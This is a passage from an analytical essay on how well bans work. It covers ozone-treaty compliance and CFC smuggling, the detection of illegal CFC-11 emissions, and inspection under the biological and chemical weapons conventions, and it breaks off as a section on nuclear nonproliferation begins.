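Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans, car air conditioners and plastic foam. They are so unreactive that hardly any break down near the ground, and they drift up into the stratosphere. Sunlight splits them there and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Scientists warned of this in the early 1970s, and in 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that now has 198 parties. Its members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances (according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office), a far larger reduction than alcohol prohibition achieved.

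### How the treaty works

Each government must keep its production and consumption below a ceiling that falls in steps. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports. The 1987 text required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. At later meetings, the members agreed to a full phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones, apart from a few exempt uses.

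Poorer countries, defined as those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year, could increase their use during a grace period, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Since 1990 they have also drawn on a Multilateral Fund that rich countries pay into. The fund covers "incremental costs", such as the new equipment a refrigerator factory needs for a different coolant, but not what the factory would have spent anyway.

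Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside the treaty. This closed the most obvious way for production to shift elsewhere, because a producer that moved to a non-member country would have lost most of its customers. Each new member also made staying outside more costly.

The treaty has no inspectors of its own. Governments report their own figures, and a committee of ten member states examines apparent violations. It usually responds with a timetable for compliance, and often with money. Russia, for example, told the other members in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, and closed its CFC plants in 2000 with foreign aid. The members did not suspend any state's trading rights until November 2025, when they barred North Korea from trading in hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), weaker ozone destroyers that had replaced many CFCs.

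### Smuggling in the 1990s

Because the phase-out deadlines were staggered, CFCs that were legal in one country could be contraband in another. From 1996 American firms could no longer make or import new CFC-12, the coolant in most car air conditioners. Tens of millions of cars still needed it, and converting one could cost several hundred dollars. Factories in Russia, China and India were still producing it. The United States had also taxed CFCs since 1990, and by 1995 the tax was $5.35 a pound, or nearly $12 a kilogram. Smugglers who evaded the tax saved that amount even before shortages pushed up the price.

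Some smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled CFCs, which were still legal to import. Others declared that their cargo was in transit to Latin America, then sold it in Florida. Customs officers in Miami reportedly ranked CFCs second to cocaine by value among goods smuggled through the port.

Estimates of CFC smuggling in the mid-1990s range from 16,000 to 38,000 tonnes a year. The upper figure is roughly a fifth of world trade in CFCs at the time, and it rests on the same sort of guesswork as estimates of drug markets. But even that figure is only about 3.5% of the roughly 1.1 million tonnes the world used in 1986, before the treaty.

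The trade shrank because demand and supply both fell. Carmakers had switched to another coolant by the mid-1990s, so demand for CFCs fell as old cars were scrapped. Drivers did not care which gas cooled their cars, whereas heroin users want heroin or something very like it. In 1999 the Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC plants, and China shut nearly all of them by mid-2007. A licensing system that members agreed in 1997 also allowed officials to compare exporters' records with importers'.

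The smuggling did less harm than the backfire argument implies. A smuggled tonne of CFCs destroys as much ozone as a legal one, so *k*, the danger multiplier in the break-even condition, is almost exactly 1. When *k* is 1, any ban that reduces total use also reduces damage to the ozone layer, however much money smugglers make.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

The most serious known violation came later and involved CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mainly to make the bubbles in insulating foam. CFC-11 still supplies about a quarter of the chlorine that reaches the stratosphere. The violation did not appear in official figures, in which governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, so some emissions were normal, but they should have been falling.

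Scientists can work out global emissions without visiting a factory. CFC-11 lasts 57.5 years in the atmosphere on average, so about 1.7% of it disappears each year. If nobody released any more, its concentration would fall at that rate. Between 2002 and 2012 it fell by only 0.85% a year, so new emissions must have been replacing about half of the loss. With nearly 6 million tonnes in the atmosphere, those emissions came to a little over 50,000 tonnes a year.

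*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reports that the decline in the concentration of CFC-11 slowed by about half after 2012. It estimates that emissions rose from 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year to 67,000 ± 3,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or 25 ± 13%.

These error ranges leave out changes in the circulation of the stratosphere, which can also slow the decline by carrying less CFC-11 up to where sunlight destroys it. Simulations by Montzka and colleagues suggested that such changes could account for as much as half of the apparent rise. They could hardly account for all of it, because the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by 50%, and no simulation with constant emissions reproduced that. After 2012, the autumn air that carried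 other industrial gases from eastern Asia to Mauna Loa in Hawaii also began to carry extra CFC-11.

Someone appeared to be making CFC-11 again, because the innocent explanation, leaks from old foam, fit the evidence poorly. Old foam could explain the emissions only if the share of CFC-11 leaking out each year had doubled in fifteen years. Emissions from demolished buildings should also have shown up first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, yet American emissions had declined.

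Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, narrowed down where the extra CFC-11 was coming from. They used monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, which are close enough to China to catch plumes of polluted air before they disperse. Spikes of CFC-11 at both stations had grown since 2012. The team used weather models to trace the plumes to their sources and find the pattern of emissions that best fitted the measurements. Eastern China released 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes more per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase coming mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

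That is about 40 to 60% of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The source of the rest is uncertain, partly because much of the world has no station near enough to detect regional emissions.

Air samples could narrow the source to two provinces but not to a factory. Some of the missing detail came in 2018, when 18 Chinese foam companies admitted to investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that Chinese authorities identified and closed some illegal plants, and emissions soon fell.

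| CFC-11 emissions, thousand tonnes a year | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 54 ± 3 (2002–2012) | about 7 (2008–2012) |
| During the rise | 67 ± 3 (2014–2016) | about 14 (2014–2017) |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The world figure dropped by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. The closures may not explain the whole drop, because other factories may have stopped out of fear after newspapers reported the story.

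All these figures are for emissions. Illegal production is much harder to estimate, because foam traps most of the gas that goes into it and releases it over decades. Estimates of how much CFC-11 the episode added to the stock in foam and equipment range from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes. Much of the illegal CFC-11 is presumably still inside walls and refrigerators, and will leak out even if the factories close.

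No one has produced good evidence that the Chinese government ordered or wanted the production. The cheats seem to have been private firms saving money, which probably explains why the remedy worked so fast. The government could close the plants without giving up anything it valued or admitting to wrongdoing of its own. A government that runs the banned plants itself has much less reason to close them when a paper in *Nature* reports the emissions.

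### When members dispute the evidence

The treaty's members have not resolved a similar discrepancy over HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making a common HCFC. Atmospheric measurements imply far larger emissions than governments report. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the members responded in November 2026 by encouraging one another to share data voluntarily and asking for more scientific analysis. Outside measurements can show that the reports are wrong, but governments still have to agree on a response.

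Some member countries are wary of having their emissions measured. An expert committee has identified ten possible sites for new stations in poorly covered regions such as southern Asia and the Middle East. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that at a meeting in July 2026, India and Saudi Arabia insisted that any stations would be voluntary and would not be used for policing. Iran asked whether neighbouring countries within a station's range would also have to consent. Under such a rule, China could have objected to the stations in South Korea and Japan that traced CFC-11 emissions to it. The members reached no decision on the new stations in November. Meanwhile, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reported a warning by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) that the existing network is shrinking.

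### The substitutes and their black market

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and HCFCs, do not destroy ozone, but many warm the climate thousands of times as strongly as carbon dioxide. In 2016 the members therefore agreed in Kigali to cut HFCs too. Rich countries must cut production and consumption by 85% by 2036, and developing countries by 80 or 85% in the 2040s. World output of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

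Uneven deadlines have again created a black market. HFC prices in the European Union rose several-fold after it cut import quotas sharply in 2018, while prices in China stayed low. In 2021 the EIA put illegal imports at 20 to 30% of the legal European trade, but that figure is rough, and no reliable global total exists. Refindustry's *EIA flags illegal refrigerant trade risks ahead of MOP38* (August 2026) reported a criminal sentence for smuggling in the United States and warnings about suspect cylinders there and in Britain.

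In this trade, *k* can rise above 1 only for counterfeits. In 2011 fake coolant made several refrigerated shipping containers explode, killing three workers. The danger is much smaller than the one the treaty addresses, but it resembles that of the poisoned liquor of the 1920s.

Governments largely agree on the remedy in principle. African states proposed free licensing software that customs offices could connect to their own systems, and Canada, the EU and several others proposed stricter licensing and reporting (Ozone Secretariat, *Issues for discussion*, 2026). In November the members failed to adopt even voluntary measures and postponed the question until 2027.

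The controls have also cost governments and patients money. The members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, a little over half of their technical panel's lowest estimate, although several donors considered the panel's estimates inflated. When American regulators withdrew asthma inhalers that used CFCs at the end of 2008, patented versions replaced cheap generic ones, and the average cost to privately insured patients rose from about $14 in 2004 to $25. Still, enforcing the ban has not required raids on homes or mass imprisonment.

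### The state of the ozone layer

The 2025 ozone hole over Antarctica was one of the smallest in decades. At its worst, the layer was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010, according to the UN's weather agency, WMO (2026). Weather changes the hole a good deal from year to year, so levels of the chemicals are better evidence of whether the phase-out is working. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared.

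According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the last full scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026.

The largest remaining threat to the ozone layer may be legal emissions, which could do more damage than violations of the treaty have. The 1987 treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Its drafters assumed that very little would escape, but more does than they expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research suggesting that these emissions, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

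### Why this ban held

Substitutes probably did the most to make the phase-out work, but many were not ready in 1987. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had scaled back its research on alternatives around 1980 because nobody would pay more for them, and expanded it when regulation looked likely. The ban helped create the substitutes that later made it easy to obey, which is a reason not to judge a proposed ban only by the alternatives already on sale.

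The phase-out was also easier because a few dozen chemical companies made nearly all the CFCs. Governments could bargain with them, and the fund could pay to close their plants one by one. This advantage weakened with time, because CFC-11 takes only common ingredients and well-known chemistry, and by 2013 someone could make it without any of the original producers. The new production was detected because the gas has no significant natural source, lasts for decades and sooner or later leaks into air that anyone can sample.

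Dangerous technologies may lack one or more of these advantages. A state that wants a weapon to frighten its neighbours cannot use a harmless substitute instead. Few producers make enriched uranium or the most advanced chips, but many laboratories can grow germs. A germ laboratory may release nothing until an accident or attack, and a data centre's heat and electricity use do not reveal what its chips are computing.

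The ozone treaty could also work with slow detection, because damage to the ozone layer builds up gradually. Illegal CFC-11 had been reaching the atmosphere for about five years before Montzka and colleagues published their finding, and it took another year to trace it to eastern China. The emissions will probably delay the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. Detection after five years would be too late for a weapon with a breakout time of months.

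## Biological and chemical weapons: the same ban without inspectors and with them

Until about 1970, diplomats treated germ weapons and poison gas as a single problem. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had outlawed the use of both in war, but left states free to make and store them. Britain proposed dealing with germ weapons first, because few armies seemed to want them. Two decades later, this had led to two treaties that forbid almost the same acts and bind almost the same states, but have very different ways of checking compliance.

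The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members may never develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. They had nine months to destroy any they already held. Vaccine research stays legal, so the same flask of bacteria can be legal or illegal depending on its owner's intent. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

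The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, in force since 1997, also defines a weapon by its purpose. But each member must declare its weapons, its weapons factories and the civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch the weapons being destroyed and visit the civilian plants. Roughly 5,000 industrial sites are open to inspection, and the OPCW has typically visited about 240 a year, or one in twenty.

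Any member that suspects another of having an undeclared site can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on that state's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's governing council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice and can keep the inspectors outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after they land, so it has about five days to remove evidence. That is little time to move a depot full of shells, but probably enough to clean a small laboratory. No member is known to have demanded a challenge inspection in nearly three decades.

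| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | 4 | about 500 |
| Declarations | Voluntary in practice; many states send none | Compulsory |
| Routine inspections | None | Weapons sites and civilian industry |
| Inspections on suspicion | Only through the Security Council | Challenge inspection, never used |
| Largest known violation | Soviet Union | Syria |

### The Soviet programme

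The Soviet Union signed the germ-weapons treaty in 1972 and, with Britain and the United States, became one of its three official custodians. At about the same time, Soviet leaders decided to expand the secret programme that the treaty required them to close. In 1973 and 1974 they set up Biopreparat, outwardly a civilian enterprise for medicines and vaccines, to do weapons research alongside the army's laboratories.

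At its height in the 1980s, Biopreparat employed perhaps 30,000 people. Estimates for the whole programme, which included the armed forces and several ministries, run to 60,000 or 65,000 at 40 to 50 sites. These figures depend heavily on defectors, especially Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat. Some of the staff also did civilian work as cover. Even at half that size, it would have been the largest germ-weapons programme in history.

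The Soviet programme had been secret since the 1920s, so the treaty did not drive it underground. The treaty gave the programme a civilian disguise and removed its main competitor, although President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, before the treaty existed. Several Soviet veterans later said that their superiors never believed Nixon and assumed the Americans were also hiding a programme. Inspectors in the United States might have reassured them, but a government that wanted the weapons anyway could have ignored the inspectors' findings.

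An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed infected meat sold on the black market, and the KGB, the security police, confiscated the hospital records. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980, during the treaty's first review conference, but the Soviet government repeated the story about meat, and the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the site.

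Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from 42 autopsies. Their findings, published in 1993, showed that the victims had inhaled the anthrax. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the meat story plausible, established the source by taking a team to the city to interview survivors and the families of the dead, and plotting where each victim had been during the day in early April. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson and colleagues, 1994), published in *Science*, reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown along that line from the north on Monday 2 April, a pattern that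 bad meat could not explain.

By then the Russian government had admitted both the military's role in the outbreak and the weapons programme behind it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, had defected to Britain in 1989, and the British and American governments had used his information to press Mikhail Gorbachev in private. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, acknowledged that the military had caused it. In a joint statement with Britain and the United States that September, Russia said that the offensive programme had continued until that March, and agreed to visits. British and American teams saw several of the civilian institutes, but the army never opened its laboratories, and the visits gradually ended in the mid-1990s. The American government still judges that Russia has an offensive programme,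 which Russia denies.

Hughes notes that several other signatories secretly expanded their germ programmes. Iraq, which had signed but not ratified, started one in the 1980s, and so did South Africa, a full member. All of these were covert state programmes of the kind Reynolds had predicted for nanotechnology.

For almost twenty years the Soviet Union nearly had the monopoly on biological weapons that Reynolds expected an imperfect ban to give rogue states. No one has shown that it used the weapons in war, and the only people they are known to have killed were Soviet citizens. This restraint was probably due partly to nuclear deterrence and partly to luck. Still, the episode is evidence against the idea that an imperfect ban must do as much harm as no ban. Without the treaty, the Soviet programme would still have existed, and other states might have built their own to match it.

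### Why the inspection protocol failed

The discoveries in Russia and Iraq persuaded many governments that the treaty needed inspectors. From 1995 a group of its members negotiated an additional agreement, or protocol, and by the spring of 2001 the group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had a text of about 200 pages. The protocol would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept some random visits, and let an international body investigate suspected violations.

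On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. The United States argued that the visits would rarely catch a cheat, because legal and illegal work use the same equipment, but would expose drug companies' trade secrets and American defences against germ attack to foreign inspectors. That autumn *The New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects that some arms-control experts considered close to the treaty's limits. These projects may have been another reason for American reluctance.

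The first objection was serious, because a scheme that visits a few declared laboratories, with warning, will probably miss violations by a determined government and may make it look compliant. But the United States offered no stronger inspection system in its place. In December it also tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year. Other countries were also an obstacle. Several developing countries wanted the protocol to weaken export controls on biological equipment, and Western states refused.

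Hughes writes that the Bush administration "withdrew the United States from the BWC" in 2001, which is wrong. The United States rejected the draft protocol but never left the convention, and it is still a member and a custodian. The error makes the ban look weaker than it was, because the attempt to check compliance failed in 2001 but no state dropped the rule against germ weapons.

A new working group has been considering verification since 2023. It is one of seven subjects on which the group must make recommendations to a review conference in 2027. After its August session, the group had only five negotiating days left, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates had made progress on a body to follow scientific developments but remained deeply divided over transfers, much as in 2001. Some states wanted easier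 access to biological materials and know-how, while others insisted on their right to refuse it.

When the group met again in Geneva on 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in a video message that AI and advances in biotechnology were making biological weapons easier to obtain. He also reminded members that their treaty still has no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

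### Destroying the declared chemical weapons

The chemical treaty has 193 members, which is nearly every state. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Eight members declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and Russia and the United States held about 94% of that. Inspectors monitored the destruction. Russia finished destroying its share in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline. Global Issues' *Syria* (2025), a reprint of a UN News article, calls the treaty the most successful disarmament treaty on record.

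The OPCW's confirmation that Russia had destroyed its chemical weapons covered only the stock Russia had declared. Less than six months later, in March 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Skripal survived, but a woman who later came across the discarded poison died. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed which nerve agent was used. Nobody knows whether it came from a hidden stock or a small new batch, and the amount needed for a murder is far too small for stockpile inspections to detect.

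Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, under Muammar Gaddafi, and declared its weapons. After rebels overthrew him in 2011, the new authorities reported chemical munitions that his government had not declared.

### Syria: what inspectors missed

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) gives an estimate of roughly 1,400 deaths, though other counts are much lower, some around 300. After the United States threatened air strikes, Syria's ally Russia brokered a deal under which President Bashar al-Assad joined the treaty. The Security Council backed the deal with a resolution.

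Syria disclosed 41 chemical facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Arab politics. Later counts give 26 sites. Syria also declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Despite the civil war, inspectors and foreign navies removed all the declared chemicals from the country by June 2014. OPCW (2025) reports that its staff verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

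But the declaration was incomplete, as Assad's government later admitted, and the government amended it repeatedly. Its answers to inspectors did not match the samples they took and the records they compared. According to Al-Bab, some omissions may have been innocent, but suspicions of deliberate concealment grew, and in 2016 the OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, complained of it in a scathing report. From 2014 until Assad's fall, the OPCW could never confirm that the declaration was accurate and complete.

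The attacks also continued. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW found the government responsible for several chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, which killed about 90 people. It attributed other attacks to the Islamic State group. Russia vetoed an extension of the investigation later in 2017, so in June 2018 the treaty's members voted to let the OPCW assign blame itself. *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (OPCW, 2026) covers how that decision has been carried out. Since the vote, OPCW investigators have attributed further attacks to Assad's forces, including a chlorine attack at Douma in April 2018 that killed 43 people. The United States bombed Syrian targets after both Khan Shaykhun and Douma, and the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

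Chlorine is an industrial chemical that towns use to clean water, so no treaty could take it away from Syria, though using it as a weapon is illegal. Once most of the sarin programme had gone, Assad's forces turned mainly to chlorine. This was displacement to another product, as from heroin to nitazenes, but this substitute was less deadly. The two worst attacks after Syria joined the treaty killed a little over 130 people in total, a tenth of the higher estimate for Ghouta. The removal of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and the fear of American bombs probably each explain part of the difference.

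Assad fled in December 2024, and the new government under Ahmed al-Sharaa opened the country to the inspectors. In 2025 they had 26 unresolved questions about Assad's declaration and information pointing to more than 100 suspect sites beyond the 26 declared, according to a United Nations briefing. War slowed the search. The OPCW had to evacuate a team in March 2026, after the American and Israeli war with Iran began, Flatoff reports. Israel had also bombed suspected chemical sites in Syria. Its foreign minister said the aim was to keep the weapons from radicals. Syria's representative told the Security Council that the strikes had halted some operations and endangered the inspectors.

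In May 2026 inspectors reached several high-priority locations and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets (Associated Press, 2026). Abdulghany (2026), in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, puts the number at more than 70 and calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. Abdulghany heads a Syrian human rights group and has campaigned on this for years, but the find supports the charge. Some of the rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. It is much harder to believe that a government forgot weapons of the type used in its most notorious attack, at several sites and together with the documents, than that it lost track of a few drums in a war. The Russian delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW was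 assigning blame before a proper investigation.

In June Syria declared another production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In July the OPCW's council restored Syria's voting rights, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026) that in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014. On 24 November the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, called this "important progress", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

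Nobody can yet say what share of the programme Assad hid. The newly found bombs that inspectors have seen destroyed were empty, and seventy munitions are few compared with 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors may not yet have visited most of the suspect sites. The new government's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told *Arms Control Today* that he doubts Syria will ever have a 100% accurate declaration.

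### A cult with money and scientists

Joy wrote his essay out of fear of small groups, and the main test of that fear so far is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult with around 10,000 followers in Japan, a large fortune and some trained scientists. Police had little legal basis to stop its weapons work because the chemical treaty was not yet in force and Japan did not make producing sarin a specific crime until after the cult had used it.

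In June 1994 the cult released sarin at night in the city of Matsumoto, and eight people died, one of them after fourteen years in a coma. On 20 March 1995 members released it on five trains of the Tokyo subway. Fourteen people died, the last of them in 2020, and more than 5,000 sought treatment. The cult also murdered a man with another nerve agent. It had earlier tried several times to spread germs and toxins in and around Tokyo, but is not known to have killed anyone that way.

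Aum's chemical attacks thus killed 23 people. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, Abdulghany's group, counts about 1,500 deaths from chemical attacks in Syria, more than sixty times Aum's total, and attributes nearly all of them to the government. With the lowest counts for Ghouta, the ratio falls to about twenty. Iraq's gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 killed between 3,200 and 5,000 people in a day. Aum had money, time and freedom to operate, but it could not kill on the scale that even a poor state's army did. Making a poison was a small part of the task, and an army also has aircraft, rockets, trained crews and no police to fear.

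The comparison is weaker evidence about the future, because it rests on one well-funded group and the tools of the early 1990s. Private attackers may also draw on a state's expertise. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific review for the government later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove the FBI's conclusion. If the FBI was right, the deadliest germ attack in recent American history came from a laboratory doing work that the treaty allows.

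### Whether the inspectors made the difference

The record appears to favour inspection. International inspectors watched states destroy 72,304 tonnes of weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, one of its depositaries, employed tens of thousands of people in a weapons programme that violated it. But the treaties also differ in other ways, some of which could explain much of this contrast.

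Low military value may explain why the great powers gave up their chemical weapons, but it was not enough to make the ban on germ weapons work. Gas is of limited use against soldiers with masks and protective suits, and it rots its containers in storage. Congress ordered the destruction of most of the old American stock in 1985, eight years before the chemical treaty was signed, so the inspectors may mostly have supervised a disposal that was going to happen anyway. The explanation also fits Syria, where gas was still useful to Assad because his targets were largely civilians without masks, and he went on using it. But generals thought even less of germ weapons, which are slow and can infect the attacker's own side, and the Soviet Union still broke the treaty of 1972 that banned them.

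Biological weapons are also easier to hide. A chemical arsenal fills depots, while a germ programme can keep a few freezers of samples and grow the rest when needed, in equipment that also makes vaccines. Mahley was therefore right on this point: the OPCW's methods would catch less if they were copied into the other treaty. They might still catch something. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors in Iraq had sweeping powers to search sites, question officials and trace imports. They found that the country had bought far more supplies for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted to an offensive germ programme. It revealed the weapons themselves only after a senior official defected that August. The inspectors needed four years, even with powers that Iraq had to accept after its defeat, and no state has volunteered for similar inspections.

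The biggest problem with comparing the two treaties directly is their timing. The Soviet Union refused intrusive inspections on its soil for decades and accepted the principle for chemical weapons only in 1987, under Gorbachev. If the negotiators of 1972 had insisted on inspectors, it would almost certainly not have signed. The political change that made a treaty with inspectors possible also made the Soviet government, and then the Russian one, more willing to disarm, and it led to the confession about germ weapons without any inspectorate.

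The two worst violations both took more than a decade to come to light, and the right to inspect did not shorten the wait. Thirteen years passed between the Sverdlovsk outbreak and Yeltsin's admission. In Syria, twelve years passed between the first official doubts about the declaration and the discovery of the hidden rockets, although the OPCW had a treaty, a budget and staff who could visit the country. In both cases the full truth came out only after the government that had lied was gone.

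The inspectors in Syria removed most of a working arsenal and then kept the doubts about the rest on the official record. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) sets out the director-general's duty to report each month to the OPCW's council and, through the UN Secretary-General, to the Security Council. Assad could not obtain a clean record, and when a cooperative government took over, it had a list of questions to start from. After Sverdlovsk, by contrast, the conflict between the American accusation and the Soviet denial remained unresolved for more than a decade, and respected scientists took both sides. Inspection seems to have been good at verifying what states had decided to give up and at showing that a declaration did not match the evidence, but poor at finding what a government had resolved to hide.

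Inspection itself did little harm. It costs the OPCW's members tens of millions of euros a year. Destroying the weapons cost the United States some $40 billion, mainly because it had to burn or neutralise them safely near towns. Governments did more damage when they acted on suspicion without waiting for inspectors. In August 1998 American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan, which had not yet joined the treaty. The United States suspected the factory of chemical weapons work, but its evidence later looked very thin. The American and British governments justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq largely by chemical and biological weapons that turned out not to exist. They invaded before UN inspectors, who had found no active programme, had finished searching.

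It would be fairer to compare the two treaties since 1992, under the same political conditions. There have been confirmed violations of the chemical weapons treaty, above all in Syria. There have been no confirmed violations of the biological weapons treaty on the Soviet scale, which could mean that states are obeying it or that nobody has been able to catch them. The United States accuses Russia and North Korea of running offensive biological weapons programmes. Both deny it, and the treaty gives no inspector the right to settle the matter.

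## Nuclear weapons: inspected civilian use, secret programmes and enforcement by force

The first serious plan for controlling atomic energy rejected the kind of inspection system that exists today. In March 1946 a panel of advisers to the American government, chaired by the public administrator David Lilienthal and guided largely by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspectors could not police nations that ran their own uranium plants. The same machines enrich uranium for power stations and for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a government meant to do next. Rival governments would doubt the inspectors' judgement and build their own plants to be safe.

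The panel's report became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, after its chairman and Dean Acheson, the diplomat who oversaw the work. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and leave harmless work such as medical research to nations. This would make checking compliance much easier, because any enrichment plant run by a nation would break the rules, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants across many countries, so that no government could gain a monopoly by seizing those on its territory.

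President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added a rule that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted states to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and settle the controls afterwards, so each side was asking the other to take the first risk. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped it from going further.

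Baruch's veto clause was probably not decisive in the plan's failure, though it often gets the blame. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, and under either version of the plan foreigners would have owned mines and run factories in the Soviet Union, one of the most closed countries on earth. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is much less ambitious. Gibbons (2021), in *The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, traces it to the fear that many states would seek the bomb, particularly after China tested one in 1964. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

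Lee and Nacht (2020) set out the NPT's bargain article by article. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may not help others to get one. All other members promise never to build or acquire one, and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. All members share peaceful nuclear technology, and the five must negotiate towards disarmament. Many states without bombs thought this unfair. Argentina's diplomats spoke of "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

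India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Any member may leave with three months' notice. A state can therefore legally build the enrichment plants that Lilienthal's panel wanted to remove from national control, learn to run them under inspection, and then withdraw.

### How safeguards work

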